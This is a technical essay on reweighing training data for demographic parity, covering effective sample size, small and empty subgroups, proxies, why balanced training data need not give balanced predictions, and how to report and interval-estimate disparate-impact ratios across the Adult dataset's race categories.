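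Unequal weights also reduce the amount of information in the data. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The training file has 7,841 high earners. Their effective sample size is about 7,390 with weights for the five race categories and about 5,920 with weights for the ten cells.

One remedy is to trim extreme weights, as *Making Online Polls More Accurate* suggests for raking. Trimming gives up some parity for stability. Capping the weights in Adult at 3 would give Black women a weighted positive rate of 18.6% and women in Other 17.9%, while the remaining cells would stay at 24.1%.

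A cell with people but no positive records can't reach parity, and it also affects the rates of the larger groups that contain it. Suppose none of the 109 women in Other had a high income. If the software left them unweighted and brought the men in Other to 24.1%, the category as a whole would be at 14.4%. Adding attributes soon produces such cells. Adult records marital status in seven categories, so including it would give 70 cells. Seven of these would be for women in Other, who actually include six high earners, so at least one of the seven cells would have none.

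An empty cell has no records to weight, but the classifier may still be used on people who belong to it. Its predictions for them will depend on patterns learned from other cells. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Population Synthesis via Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (2026) points out in its discussion of raking that reweighting a fixed sample can't produce combinations that the sample lacks.

Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Demographic Parity*, fill gaps in the data with pseudo-counts, which are small fractions of a record. They add these for every label, but only to combinations of personal characteristics that occur in the data, because they consider it misleading to extrapolate far beyond them. They then use iterative proportional fitting to impose parity across the cells while preserving how the non-sensitive attributes, such as education, relate to the label and to the sensitive attributes.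 They tested the method on US wage data with six cells, formed from two sexes and three racial or ethnic groups. The output is a probability distribution from which they generate synthetic training records. A cell without positive records can therefore reach parity, but all its positive records are synthetic.

### Methods for many small cells

Reweighing by cell fails when there are enough sensitive attributes. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 US communities, with 18 binary sensitive attributes. These attributes could form 262,144 cells, but only 1,180 contain any communities, and 1,175 of those each contain at most 1% of the data. At least 366 cells must contain exactly one community, and therefore only one label, so the weight formula can't bring these cells to a common rate.

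One way to give small subgroups less importance is to multiply each subgroup's gap from the overall rate by its share of the population, as Kearns and colleagues do. In Adult, white women have a gap of 12.2 percentage points and make up 26.5% of the records, so their weighted gap is 3.2 points. Women in the race category "Other" have a larger gap, 18.6 points, but their weighted gap is only 0.06 points.

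However, many small gaps can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 100 equally large cells, 50 for men and 50 for women, and the rate is 10 points above average in every men's cell and 10 points below average in every women's cell. Each cell's weighted gap is only 0.1 points, but men and women differ by 20 points. Parity across cells guarantees parity for each attribute only if it holds in every cell, so a method that neglects small cells has to check each attribute separately.

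Kim and colleagues choose a list of groups to protect. The list includes every group defined by one attribute value or a pair of values, and any individual cell above a minimum size, which was 1% of the records for the Adult and the Communities and Crime datasets. During training, a second model searches for differences between the scores of people inside and outside these groups, and a penalty pushes the classifier to remove them. One such model covers the whole list, which keeps the computation manageable.

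Kim and colleagues compared the method with three others on four datasets, averaging over five random splits. On Adult, with 16 cells of which two were small, it did about as well as a simple penalty on each attribute's gap and a method based on the work of Kearns and colleagues. On Communities and Crime, it balanced fairness and accuracy better than the simple penalty, both across cells and for single attributes, and better than the Kearns-based method for single attributes. But it could not guarantee fairness in very small cells, even when the minimum cell size was set low. They recommend a moderate minimum, so that the method focuses on cells where fairness in the training data is likely to carry over to new data.

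*FairReweighing* computes weights without dividing the data into cells. Its test on the percentages of Black, White and Asian residents also used Communities and Crime. Few communities have exactly the same percentages, so counting identical records would be useless. The method instead uses similar communities to estimate how common each combination of percentages and crime rate is. It either counts the communities within a fixed distance or gives closer ones more influence. It then applies the usual weight formula to all three percentages at once.

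The reduction in unfairness reported earlier came with a loss of accuracy. The model explained 53% or 49% of the variation in crime rates, depending on the version, down from 64%. These results are not evidence about demographic parity, because the paper targets separation. The smoothing also does not help with categories such as race and sex in Adult, which have no natural distance between them.

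### Choosing which attributes to combine

Dividing the data by a sensitive attribute is not always the best way to reduce a disparity between its groups. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, trained 306 models on images and text to test how the choice of subgroups affects four bias-reduction methods. In one of their four datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected the training data so that having a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. In the test data, pacemakers and the diagnosis were unrelated, so a model that relied on pacemakers would do badly.

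The other datasets also had one attribute that was misleadingly linked to the label and a second, like sex, that affected the strength of that link. Defining subgroups by the second attribute alone reduced performance in 10 of 16 experiments and had no effect in four. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two subgroups defined by the second attribute, averaged over the two reweighting methods.

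| Subgroups used to reduce bias | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 points |
| Sex-like attribute | 7.2 points |
| Sex-like attribute and label | 7.4 points |
| Misleading attribute and label | 3.2 points |
| Both attributes and label | 2.0 points |

Alloula and colleagues wanted accurate predictions on unbiased data, not demographic parity, and did not test Kamiran and Calders' weights. But one can calculate how those weights would affect their training data. Half of each sex has the diagnosis, so reweighing by sex would give every record a weight of 1 and leave the misleading link unchanged. Reweighing the four groups formed by sex and pacemaker would remove the link entirely, with weights of up to 10 for the rarest combinations.

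Choosing subgroups this way requires knowing or suspecting what causes the disparity, and having data that record it. Alloula and colleagues found that splitting subgroups more finely made no significant difference to performance, so when the cause is uncertain, including an extra attribute may do little harm if the cells remain large enough.

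## Whether balanced training data gives balanced predictions

Reference weights, common-rate weights and cell weights all bring the weighted training data exactly to parity. The algebra does not guarantee parity in the predictions, which matter more to the people a classifier assesses. Kamiran and Calders expected a classifier trained on data without discrimination to discriminate less. In experiments it usually does, but often only about half of the gap disappears.

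### Why parity may not carry over

Suppose an employer accepted 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The only other information about the applicants is whether they have a degree.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 56 of 80 accepted | 14 of 20 accepted |
| Without a degree | 4 of 20 accepted | 16 of 80 accepted |
| All | 60 of 100 accepted | 30 of 100 accepted |

The employer accepted 70% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without, regardless of sex. Men did better overall because four times as many men as women had degrees.

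Reweighing gives accepted women a weight of 1.5, rejected women 0.79, accepted men 0.75 and rejected men 1.38, so that both sexes have a weighted positive rate of 45%. A classifier trained on these data, with education as its only input, estimates a 63% chance of acceptance for people with a degree and 27% for people without one. Without the weights, the estimates would be 70% and 20%. With or without the weights, a cut-off of 50% means that the classifier accepts only people with a degree, who make up 80% of men and 20% of women. The predictions therefore have a gap of 60 percentage points, twice the gap in the employer's own decisions, even though the weighted training data are at parity.

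Education acts as a proxy for sex. The weights make the label independent of sex but not of education, and men and women still differ in education. Adult contains stronger proxies. Its relationship attribute has the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal many people's sex, and native country is related to race.

The cut-off also matters. Reweighing narrows the gap between men's and women's average estimates from 30 points to 21, but nobody's estimate crosses the 50% cut-off, so no decision changes. Adding sex to the inputs would lead to the same decisions, with estimates of 56% for men and 82% for women with a degree, and 12% for men and 32% for women without one.

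Finally, the applicants the classifier later assesses are not weighted. The weights change how often each level of education occurs in the training data, as well as how often each label does, so 75% of men and 26% of women in the weighted data have degrees. Among the applicants, the shares are still 80% and 20%.

### When the other features determine the label

The effect of the weights is easiest to calculate for an ideal classifier that has race as an input and learns exact probabilities. The weights multiply each person's odds of the favourable label by the odds at the target rate (the overall rate or the reference subgroup's rate) divided by their subgroup's original odds. For Black people in the Adult training file, common-rate weights multiply the odds by 2.24, so the new odds exceed 1 if the original probability was above 1 / (1 + 2.24), or 31%. Reweighing therefore works like setting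 a separate cut-off for each subgroup, and changing the reference works like changing the cut-off for everyone.

| Race category | Original probability needed with common-rate weights | Original probability needed with White as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| White | 52% | 50% |
| Black | 31% | 29% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 53% | 51% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 29% | 28% |
| Other | 24% | 23% |

These cut-offs depend only on positive rates, but parity in the predictions also depends on how many people in each subgroup have probabilities close to the cut-off. If few Black people have an original probability between 31% and 50%, reweighing hardly changes how many of them get the favourable label. If many do, reweighing could raise their rate of favourable labels past parity.

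In the limiting case, the features completely determine the label, so everyone with the same age, education, occupation and so on has the same income label. Every probability is then 0 or 1, and moving the cut-off from 50% to 31% changes no predictions. A flexible learner, meaning one that can represent any pattern in the data, predicts every label correctly with or without weights. On Adult, every race category would keep its original positive rate, even though the weights count each high-earning Black person almost twice in training.

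At the opposite extreme, the features carry no information about the label. Everyone in a subgroup then has the same probability, and reweighing moves it to 24.1% in every subgroup, so the scores reach exact parity. Real datasets lie between these extremes, and reweighing should generally change the scores less when the features predict the label well.

A large neural network can approach the limiting case even if the features don't determine the label in the population, because it can memorise the training records. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) reviews earlier research in which weights had no effect on neural networks trained by gradient descent. Once a network fits every label with confidence, the weights only multiply errors that are already close to zero. Other studies in the review found that weighting needs regularisation, which limits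 how closely a network fits its training data. The research concerns weights in general, not specifically Kamiran and Calders' weights, and the networks all used one family of loss functions. Even so, it is a reason for caution when reweighing data for a network without regularisation.

### Predictions on the Adult data

Using FairPrep, their software for comparing pre-processing methods, Oldfield and colleagues found that the ratio of women's to men's positive rates in Adult rose from 0.36 to 1. They calculated this on the whole dataset before training any model, so it is not evidence about a classifier. The ratios for COMPAS and a German credit dataset also rose to 1, from 0.79 and 0.90.

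In one experiment, a logistic regression was trained on the Adult dataset and its cut-off was varied from 0.01 to 0.99. Reweighing generally brought the two groups' predicted positive rates closer together across this range, while balanced accuracy stayed about the same. The resulting curves show an improvement but not exact parity. Part of each curve is uninformative because, with a cut-off of 0.01, almost everyone gets the favourable label, so the ratio of the two rates is close to 1 whatever the weights.

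*Boosting Fair Classifier Generalization through Adaptive Priority Reweighing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for a single cut-off. At 0.5, logistic regression on Adult had a gap of 16.3 percentage points between men and women in unweighted test data. Reweighing reduced the gap to 8.0 points and lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.4%. Weights that remove the entire gap from the training data thus removed about half of it from the predictions. On COMPAS, the gap between two racial groups fell by less than a quarter, from 20.5 points to 15.8. These results are consistent with the average fall of 20% that Chen and colleagues found when they reweighed by cell.

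Hu and colleagues also measured equal opportunity, which compares the share of actual high earners that the classifier identifies in each group. In the Adult results, reweighing widened the gap between men and women from 9.1 points to 15.0. They report only the size of the gap, not which group it favored. Reweighing may have reversed the gap, so that the classifier went from missing a larger share of high-earning women to missing a larger share of high-earning men.

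In experiments on Adult published in 2011, Kamiran and Calders found that reweighing narrowed the gap in predictions but did not close it. They used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as an unweighted test set. They tested naive Bayes, decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, which label a person according to the most similar training records. Reweighing kept accuracy high, but massaging and preferential sampling gave a better balance between accuracy and a small gap.

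Preferential sampling reduced the gap from 17.93 points to 0.11 with a nearest-neighbour classifier, and from 16.48 points to 3.32 with a decision tree. The decision tree's accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. Massaging and preferential sampling change borderline records, whereas reweighing treats all records with the same subgroup and label alike. This probably explains much of their advantage, because a small change in the score can change the decision only for borderline records.

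### How the gap narrows

A method can narrow a gap by raising the lower rate, lowering the higher one, or both. Ionescu and colleagues used synthetic data with accurate labels and known true differences between groups to find out which of these reweighing does.

Each dataset had 10,000 records, with 7,000 for training and 3,000 for testing. Group A made up either 20% or 50% of the records, and 7%, 10% or 13.5% of its members had the condition the models had to detect. The rate in group B was always 10%. This gave six combinations of size and rate. Three other features helped to predict the condition and had the same distribution in both groups, so none could act as a proxy for group. Ionescu and colleagues computed the weights from the training records alone, trained six classifiers with and without them, and repeated the procedure 3,000 times. The classifiers were two versions of logistic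 regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting (which also combines many trees) and a small neural network.

Reweighing made no meaningful difference when the two groups had the same rate. For logistic regression, it reduced the gap in positive predictions from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when group A had the higher rate, and from 3.8 to 1.7 points when group A had the lower rate. The table shows the change in each group's share of positive predictions.

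| Setting | Higher-rate group | Lower-rate group |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-rate group is 20% of the data | 12.6% → 11.1% | 8.5% → 9.0% |
| Equal sizes, true rates of 13.5% and 10% | 12.6% → 11.7% | 8.5% → 9.5% |
| Equal sizes, true rates of 10% and 7% | 8.5% → 7.5% | 4.7% → 5.8% |
| Higher-rate group is 80% of the data | 8.5% → 8.1% | 4.7% → 6.4% |

Reweighing lowered the higher rate in every setting. The fall was largest, at 1.5 points, when the higher-rate group was a minority. In that setting the majority's rate rose by only 0.4 points, so the gap narrowed mostly because the minority's rate fell.

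The design of the simulation explains why the gaps halved. Ionescu and colleagues set the log-odds of the condition 0.7 higher for members of the higher-rate group than for members of the other group with the same features. The other features have the same distribution in both groups, so the predictions reach parity only if this whole difference is removed. Reweighing removes only the difference between the log-odds of the groups' overall rates, which is 0.34 for rates of 13.5% and 10%. This difference is smaller than 0.7 because many people's other features already make the condition very likely or very unlikely, so group membership barely changes their probability of having it. Reweighing therefore leaves about half of the 0.7 difference. For rates of 10% and 7%, the same calculation leaves 44%, close to the 45% of the gap that remained in the simulation.

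Because the model made fewer positive predictions, it also missed more cases, about 82 more per 10,000 members of the higher-rate minority. The difference between the two groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of that reduction came from the rise in the minority's miss rate. When the higher-rate group was the majority, the corresponding share was 15%.

The pattern was similar for the other classifiers. The miss rate of a higher-rate minority rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points, and rose less for the tree-based methods than for logistic regression and the neural network. For the decision tree, reweighing increased the difference in miss rates in this setting from 0.3 to 4.3 points, with more missed cases in the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier, so someone who checked only accuracy and demographic parity would not have noticed the extra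 missed cases.

Whether the shift does harm depends on how accurate the labels are. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If a minority group has a higher true rate and doctors record its cases accurately, reweighing lowers its predicted risk and leads to more missed cases. If doctors screen the group less often, its recorded rate may be lower than its true rate, and reweighing may partly correct the error.

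### What the simulations suggest for Asian-Pac-Islander people

Ionescu and colleagues found that reweighing did the most harm when a small group had a high positive rate. Asian-Pac-Islander people in the Adult dataset are such a group, but the study covered only two groups and did not use Adult, so what follows is an inference from its formula for logistic regression.

With common-rate weights, the formula gives a shift in log-odds of −0.13 for Asian-Pac-Islander people, −0.08 for White people, and between 0.81 and 1.14 for the other three categories. Asian-Pac-Islander people would therefore lose the most, but their shift is only half of the −0.26 in the simulation. Only those with an original probability between 50% and 53%, probably few people, would lose a favourable prediction. With White as the reference, the shift for Asian-Pac-Islander people shrinks to −0.05.

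The risk is greater when the weights are based on both race and sex. Asian-Pac-Islander men have a positive rate of 33.6%, so common-rate weights for the ten cells would shift their log-odds by −0.47, compared with −0.38 for White men. Asian-Pac-Islander men would then need an original probability of about 61% to get a favourable prediction. If White men were the reference, their own shift would be zero and the shift for Asian-Pac-Islander men would be about −0.08.

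Two things could change this conclusion. The Asian-Pac-Islander rate is uncertain enough that it might be lower than the White rate in another sample. The formula also assumes that race is one of the model's inputs. If race is left out, any effect would have to come through proxies such as native country, and Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the effects on each group are then harder to predict.

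### Refined weights

Several researchers have tried to improve on weights that depend only on subgroup and label. Liang, Hsieh and Lee (2024), in *A refined reweighing technique for nondiscriminatory classification*, address the problem of proxies by giving a separate weight to each combination of subgroup, label and other features. To find the weights, they solve a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem, which minimises

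A + λ × B

A measures how much the weighted frequency of each label differs between the two groups among people with the same features. B measures how far the weights are from Kamiran and Calders' weights. The user chooses λ. The total weight of each combination of group and label must be the same as under ordinary reweighing, so the training data remain at parity for every λ. A very large λ produces the ordinary weights.

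In the employer's data, a λ close to zero gives accepted applicants a weight of 0.64 if they have a degree and 2.25 if they don't. The weighted acceptance rate is 45% for both men and women, with or without a degree. Education no longer predicts acceptance, so it can't act as a proxy, but the classifier has also lost its only useful input. A larger λ preserves more of the information in education and more of the gap.

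Liang and colleagues tested the method on Adult with sex as the sensitive attribute. When all the inputs were categories, such as age bands, refined weights gave fairer and more accurate predictions than ordinary reweighing. With the original numerical inputs, the predictions were only marginally fairer. In both versions of the data, ordinary reweighing did about as well as deleting the column for sex. Kamiran and Calders had found that deleting this column made no difference to a decision tree. Liang and colleagues used logistic regression and fewer than six attributes, so their remaining data may have contained fewer proxies for sex.

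The simulations are weak evidence. They generated the other features independently of the sensitive attribute, so the data contain no proxies for it, and proxies are the main reason for refining the weights. The classifiers were also barely better than guessing.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that parity in the training labels leads to parity in the predictions only if each group's rate of positive predictions in the test data is close to its rate of positive labels in the weighted training data. Refined weights may make this more likely but don't guarantee it.

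The derivation and the tests cover only two groups, although Liang and colleagues say the method extends to more. With five race categories, A would have to compare either all ten pairs of categories or each category with a reference. Small categories would be a problem, because the 25 high earners in Other cannot cover many combinations of age, education and occupation.

### Adaptive weights

Hu and colleagues adjust the weights according to the classifier's predictions. Their method, adaptive priority reweighing, starts with equal group weights and repeats four steps.

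1. Train the classifier and record its predictions.
2. For each combination of group and label, divide the share of predictions one would expect under independence by the observed share.
3. Multiply the combination's current weight by the result. A constant in the formula prevents sudden changes.
4. Within each combination, give more weight to records whose scores are close to the cut-off.

For example, if the classifier gives the favourable label to 20% of people overall but only 10% of women, the weight of women who have the favourable label in the training data roughly doubles before the next round. Ordinary reweighing stops once the training labels are at parity, whereas this method continues until the predictions are close to parity.

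On the Adult test data, the method had a gap between men and women of 0.14 percentage points and an accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 8.0 points and 83.4% for ordinary reweighing. Most of the improvement seems to come from updating the weights repeatedly, because an earlier iterative method, which gives equal weight to all records with the same group and label, had a gap of 1.0 points and nearly the same accuracy.

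Giving priority to borderline records helps mainly with new data. The earlier method's gap rose from 0.01 points on the training data to 1.0 on the test data, while the gap for adaptive priority reweighing rose from 0.02 to 0.14.

Hu and colleagues defined and tested the method for two groups. Its formula compares each group's predicted rate with the overall predicted rate, so extending it to five race categories should be as simple as it is for common-rate weights. Using a reference subgroup would mean replacing the overall rate with the reference's predicted rate and leaving the reference's weights unchanged. But Other has 271 people, so its predicted rate could vary a good deal by chance, and repeated updates might fit the weights to that noise.

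### Evolved weights

Of these three alternatives, only Saini and colleagues' evolved weights have been tested with more than two subgroups. Six of their eleven datasets have two sensitive attributes with two values each, which gives four subgroups and eight weights. The datasets do not include Adult, and none of these six tests uses a single attribute with several categories, such as race in Adult.

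The genetic algorithm starts with 20 random sets of weights and runs for 50 generations. It scores each set on the accuracy of the resulting predictions and on the largest difference in positive rates between any two cells, so it doesn't depend on parity carrying over from the training data.

The evolved weights did significantly better than both equal weights and Kamiran and Calders' weights on ten of the eleven datasets when the goals were accuracy and demographic parity. But the comparison favours the evolved weights, because a method scores higher if it offers a wide range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. The genetic algorithm tries up to 1,000 sets of weights, whereas each of the other methods has a single set and varies only the model's random seed. The result shows that searching for weights can produce better options than the formula, but not how much better a single model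 would be in practice.

Saini and colleagues also warn that a search of this kind can reduce the gap without helping anyone. In their example, a classifier initially gives the favourable label to three of the four people in group B and neither of the two in group A. After reweighing, it gives the label to one person in group B and still to nobody in group A. The gap falls from 75 percentage points to 25 and accuracy stays at 67%, but two people have lost a favourable prediction and nobody has gained one.

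## Reporting disparate impact between pairs of subgroups

Saini and colleagues scored evolved weights by the largest difference between any two subgroups, which is one of several ways to reduce many comparisons to a single number. The disparate impact of race in the Adult training file is 0.35, 0.48, 0.60 or 0.96, depending on which groups one compares. In correctly reweighed training data, the ratios for all ten pairs of subgroups equal 1, so the choice of comparison matters mainly for the original labels and for a classifier's predictions.

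### The ten pairs in Adult

The table divides the positive rate of the category in each row by the rate of the category in each column.

| | White | Black | Asian-Pac-Islander | Amer-Indian-Eskimo | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1 | 2.07 | 0.96 | 2.21 | 2.77 |
| Black | 0.48 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.07 | 1.34 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1.04 | 2.14 | 1 | 2.29 | 2.88 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 1 | 1.25 |
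| Other | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1 |

Each pair appears twice, once with each category in the denominator. Black, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other each have less than half the rate of either White or Asian-Pac-Islander. When the lower rate is divided by the higher, eight of the ten pairs have a ratio below 0.8. The exceptions are White with Asian-Pac-Islander (0.96) and Black with Amer-Indian-Eskimo (0.93). The ratio of Other to Amer-Indian-Eskimo is 0.797, which rounds to 0.80 but falls below a strict threshold of 0.8.

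### Which comparisons to make

Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, sets out three options for a sensitive attribute with k subgroups:

- compare every pair, which takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons;
- compare each subgroup with everyone else, which takes k comparisons;
- compare each subgroup with one chosen group, which takes k − 1 comparisons.

For race in Adult, this means ten, five or four comparisons. Comparing each category with everyone else gives the following results.

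| Race category | Positive rate | Rate of everyone else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25.6% | 15.3% | 1.68 |
| Black | 12.4% | 25.3% | 0.49 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 26.6% | 24.0% | 1.11 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 11.6% | 24.2% | 0.48 |
| Other | 9.2% | 24.2% | 0.38 |

The ratio in the White row is the reciprocal of the ratio from the merged comparison of White with non-White. In the other rows, "everyone else" is mostly White, so the ratios are close to those against White alone. Comparing each subgroup with everyone else can also hide a disparity completely. Suppose three equally large subgroups have rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The middle subgroup has a ratio of exactly 1 because the other two average 20%, although its rate is twice that of one subgroup and two thirds that of the other.

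Comparing every subgroup with one chosen group preserves all the information in the full matrix of pairwise ratios. The four ratios to White are enough to rebuild it. For example, dividing the Black-to-White ratio (0.48) by the Other-to-White ratio (0.36) gives the Black-to-Other ratio. Information is lost only when someone reports just a few of the four ratios or condenses them into a summary.

Žliobaitė calls the group chosen for comparison the regular group, meaning the one without legal protection, while Duong and Conrad describe the same option as a comparison with the unprivileged group. If Other were the chosen group in the Adult dataset, all four ratios would be above 1, and a check for ratios below 0.8 would flag none of them.

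### Summaries of the comparisons

Duong and Conrad give formulas for three summaries based on differences. One adds up the gaps between all pairs, another divides this sum by the number of pairs, and the last takes the largest gap:

average gap = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × sum over all pairs of |r_a − r_b|

largest gap = highest rate − lowest rate

The lowest ratio, which is the lowest rate divided by the highest, is the equivalent of the largest gap. In Adult, the sum of the gaps is 97.4 percentage points, the average is 9.7, the largest is 17.3 and the lowest ratio is 0.35.

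The sum depends on how many categories the data have. Combining Amer-Indian-Eskimo with Other leaves six pairs and lowers the sum from 97.4 to 61.4 points, although nobody's income has changed. The average rises slightly, from 9.7 to 10.2.

The summaries can also differ on whether an intervention helped. For example, reweighing the Adult dataset with race coded as White or non-White had the following effects on the five categories.

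| Summary | Original data | After reweighing White against non-White |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 17.3 points | 23.7 points |
| Average gap | 9.7 points | 10.6 points |
| Lowest ratio | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Both measures of the gap got worse, while the lowest ratio improved because the lowest rate rose by a larger percentage than the highest.

Based on conversations with legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the maximum of all the comparisons. An alternative is to add up the comparisons, weighted by group size, but this gives small subgroups little influence. In the Adult dataset, the average gap to the White rate, weighted this way, is 10.8 points. Closing the entire gap for Other, the worst-off category, would lower it only to 9.8.

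Duong and Conrad compare the sum to utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total welfare, and the largest gap to John Rawls's view that a society should give priority to its worst-off members. The comparison with Rawls holds only if the gap narrows because the lowest rate rises, so any summary should include the subgroups' rates.

### Which rate goes in the denominator

Swapping the two rates inverts the ratio. The Black rate is 0.48 times the White rate, and the White rate is 2.07 times the Black rate. Both ratios are correct, but a threshold of 0.8 flags only the first. If either rate can be the numerator, an equivalent upper threshold of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 is also needed.

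*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) puts the highest rate on top in the ratio between extremes, so its formula would give 2.88 for Adult instead of 0.35. Averaging ratios can also be misleading. If one subgroup has half the reference's rate and another has twice the rate, the average ratio is 1.25, which makes the subgroups look better off than the reference overall. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this, because the logarithms of 0.5 and 2 sum to zero.

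Even a check with both thresholds can miss a large disparity. Suppose the reference has a rate of 20%, subgroup a has 16% and subgroup b has 25%. Their ratios to the reference are 0.8 and 1.25, so both just pass. But the ratio of a to b is

0.8 / 1.25 = 0.64

This can't happen if the reference has the highest rate, r_H. For any subgroups a and b, r_b is at most r_H, so

r_a / r_b ≥ r_a / r_H

If every subgroup has at least 0.8 of the highest rate, every pair has a ratio of at least 0.8. The same check against a reference with a lower rate doesn't guarantee this, because a subgroup with exactly 0.8 of the reference's rate passes but has less than 0.8 of the highest rate. Stricter limits restore the guarantee for any reference. If all ratios to the reference lie between the square root of 0.8 (about 0.894) and its inverse (about 1.118), no pair has a ratio below 0.8.

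### White as the reference in Adult

Asian-Pac-Islander has the highest rate in the training file, but studies often compare the other categories with White, whose rate is slightly lower. Only a category with a rate between about 20.5% and 21.3% would pass against White and fail against Asian-Pac-Islander, and no category is in that range. The choice of reference group could still matter for a classifier's predictions, where the gap between the two rates may be wider.

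*LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports each group's results on Adult relative to a reference group. The references were men, White people and people aged 45 to 54, on the grounds that these categories have the highest income in the dataset. The results come from a small neural network trained with a method that changes each record's weight during training, according to how confidently the model predicts its label, and does not use race.

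For race, this reason doesn't hold in the training file, judging by the share of high earners. White people have the largest number of high earners because there are so many of them. The stability of the White rate would have been a better reason for the choice. The results for the test data are consistent with this. The table shows how far each category's share of positive predictions was from the White share, in percentage points.

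| Race category | People in test data | Without LiLAW | With LiLAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 968 | −12.11 | −11.49 |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 331 | +3.98 | +3.39 |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 94 | −7.27 | −10.16 |
| Other | 72 | −12.76 | −12.45 |

Without LiLAW, the largest gap between White and any other subgroup is 12.8 points. The largest gap across all pairs is 16.7 points, between Asian-Pac-Islander and Other, so a reader who looks only at the gaps to White would underestimate the disparity by about a quarter. LiLAW reduces this gap to 15.8 points, and it also reduces the largest gap to White.

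The Amer-Indian-Eskimo gap widened by 2.9 points, but with 94 people in the test data, that is about three predictions. The share of the group's high earners who were identified went from 2.9 points above the share for White people to 11.4 points below it. If the group has about the same proportion of high earners as it does in the training file, only around 11 of the 94 people are high earners, so one or two changed predictions could account for the whole reversal. Moturu and colleagues warn that results for small groups can fluctuate.

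### Confidence intervals for the ratios

A confidence interval shows how much of a ratio could be due to chance, assuming the records are a random sample from a larger population. An employer needs one to judge whether the same selection process would treat future applicants differently, but not to report what share of last year's applicants it hired, because that share is known exactly.

The usual method calculates the interval for the logarithm of the ratio and then converts it back. Let x_a be the number of positive records in subgroup a and n_a its size, and likewise for b. The standard error of the logarithm is

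s = √(1/x_a − 1/n_a + 1/x_b − 1/n_b)

To get the 95% interval, one divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96 × s).

For Other and White, the terms for Other are 1/25 − 1/271 = 0.0363, and those for White add only 0.0001. The standard error is therefore 0.191, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from having only 25 high earners in Other. The factor is 1.45, so the ratio of 0.36 has an interval from 0.25 to 0.52, which is wide but still far below 0.8.

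The ratio of Other's rate to Amer-Indian-Eskimo's is 0.80, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.29. The data are compatible with a rate for Other that is half that of Amer-Indian-Eskimo or more than a quarter higher. One more high earner in Other would raise the ratio to 0.83, moving it above the four-fifths threshold. It therefore makes little sense to label this pair as passing or failing.

For the six of the ten pairs that combine a category from the upper tier with one from the lower tier, the entire interval is below 0.8. For the other four pairs, the interval includes 1.

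Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, argue that reporting a ratio without an interval can lead to false findings of discrimination. In a version of Adult with 29,825 records, the ratio of women's to men's rates was 0.36, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.39. For ethnic origin, divided into two groups, the ratio was 0.60, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.64. A later survey by Besse and colleagues gives nearly the same ratios with narrower intervals, from 0.343 to 0.377 for sex and from 0.566 to 0.635 for origin. In the German credit data, the ratio for origin was 0.77, which is below the four-fifths threshold, but the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be on either side of the threshold.

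Intervals also help show whether a model has made a disparity worse. In the 2018 paper, a logistic regression that used sex as an input lowered the ratio for sex from 0.36 in the labels to 0.25 in the predictions. The interval for the predictions, 0.21 to 0.30, doesn't overlap the interval for the labels. For origin, the ratio fell from 0.60 to 0.51, but the interval for the predictions, 0.41 to 0.60, overlaps the one for the labels. Removing the sensitive attributes from the inputs changed the ratio by only 0.02 for sex and 0.05 for origin, which Besse and colleagues did not find significant.

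A symmetrical interval around the ratio itself hardly differs from the logarithmic interval when groups are large, but the difference becomes noticeable when they are small. For Other and White, the symmetrical interval would be 0.23 to 0.50 instead of 0.25 to 0.52. For a subgroup with three positives among a hundred people, it would extend below zero, which is impossible for a ratio of rates. The logarithmic interval also stays consistent when the ratio is inverted. White has 2.77 times the rate of Other, with an interval from 1.91 to 4.03, and these limits are the reciprocals of 0.52 and 0.25 before rounding.

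### Why the largest gap is usually too large

Another weakness of the largest gap and the lowest ratio is that chance tends to push them away from parity. Lum and colleagues show that common summaries of the differences between groups overestimate those differences on average, especially when some groups are small. Sampling error often raises the highest observed rate and lowers the lowest, so the gap between them includes both errors.

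To estimate the size of this effect for Adult, suppose all five race categories had a true rate of 24.1%. The average gap between the highest and lowest observed rates would still be about four percentage points in samples the size of the training file, and about seven points in samples the size of the test data used by Moturu and colleagues. The lowest ratio would then typically be below 0.8, so the four-fifths rule would often flag a population at exact parity.

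On average, the observed variance of the group rates equals the true variance plus the mean of the groups' sampling variances. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of that mean. To get an interval, they use bootstrapping, which draws many new samples from the data. Each draw adds its own sampling variance, so they subtract a second correction. In their example with the Adult dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences in a model's performance between groups, but the corrected estimate did not.

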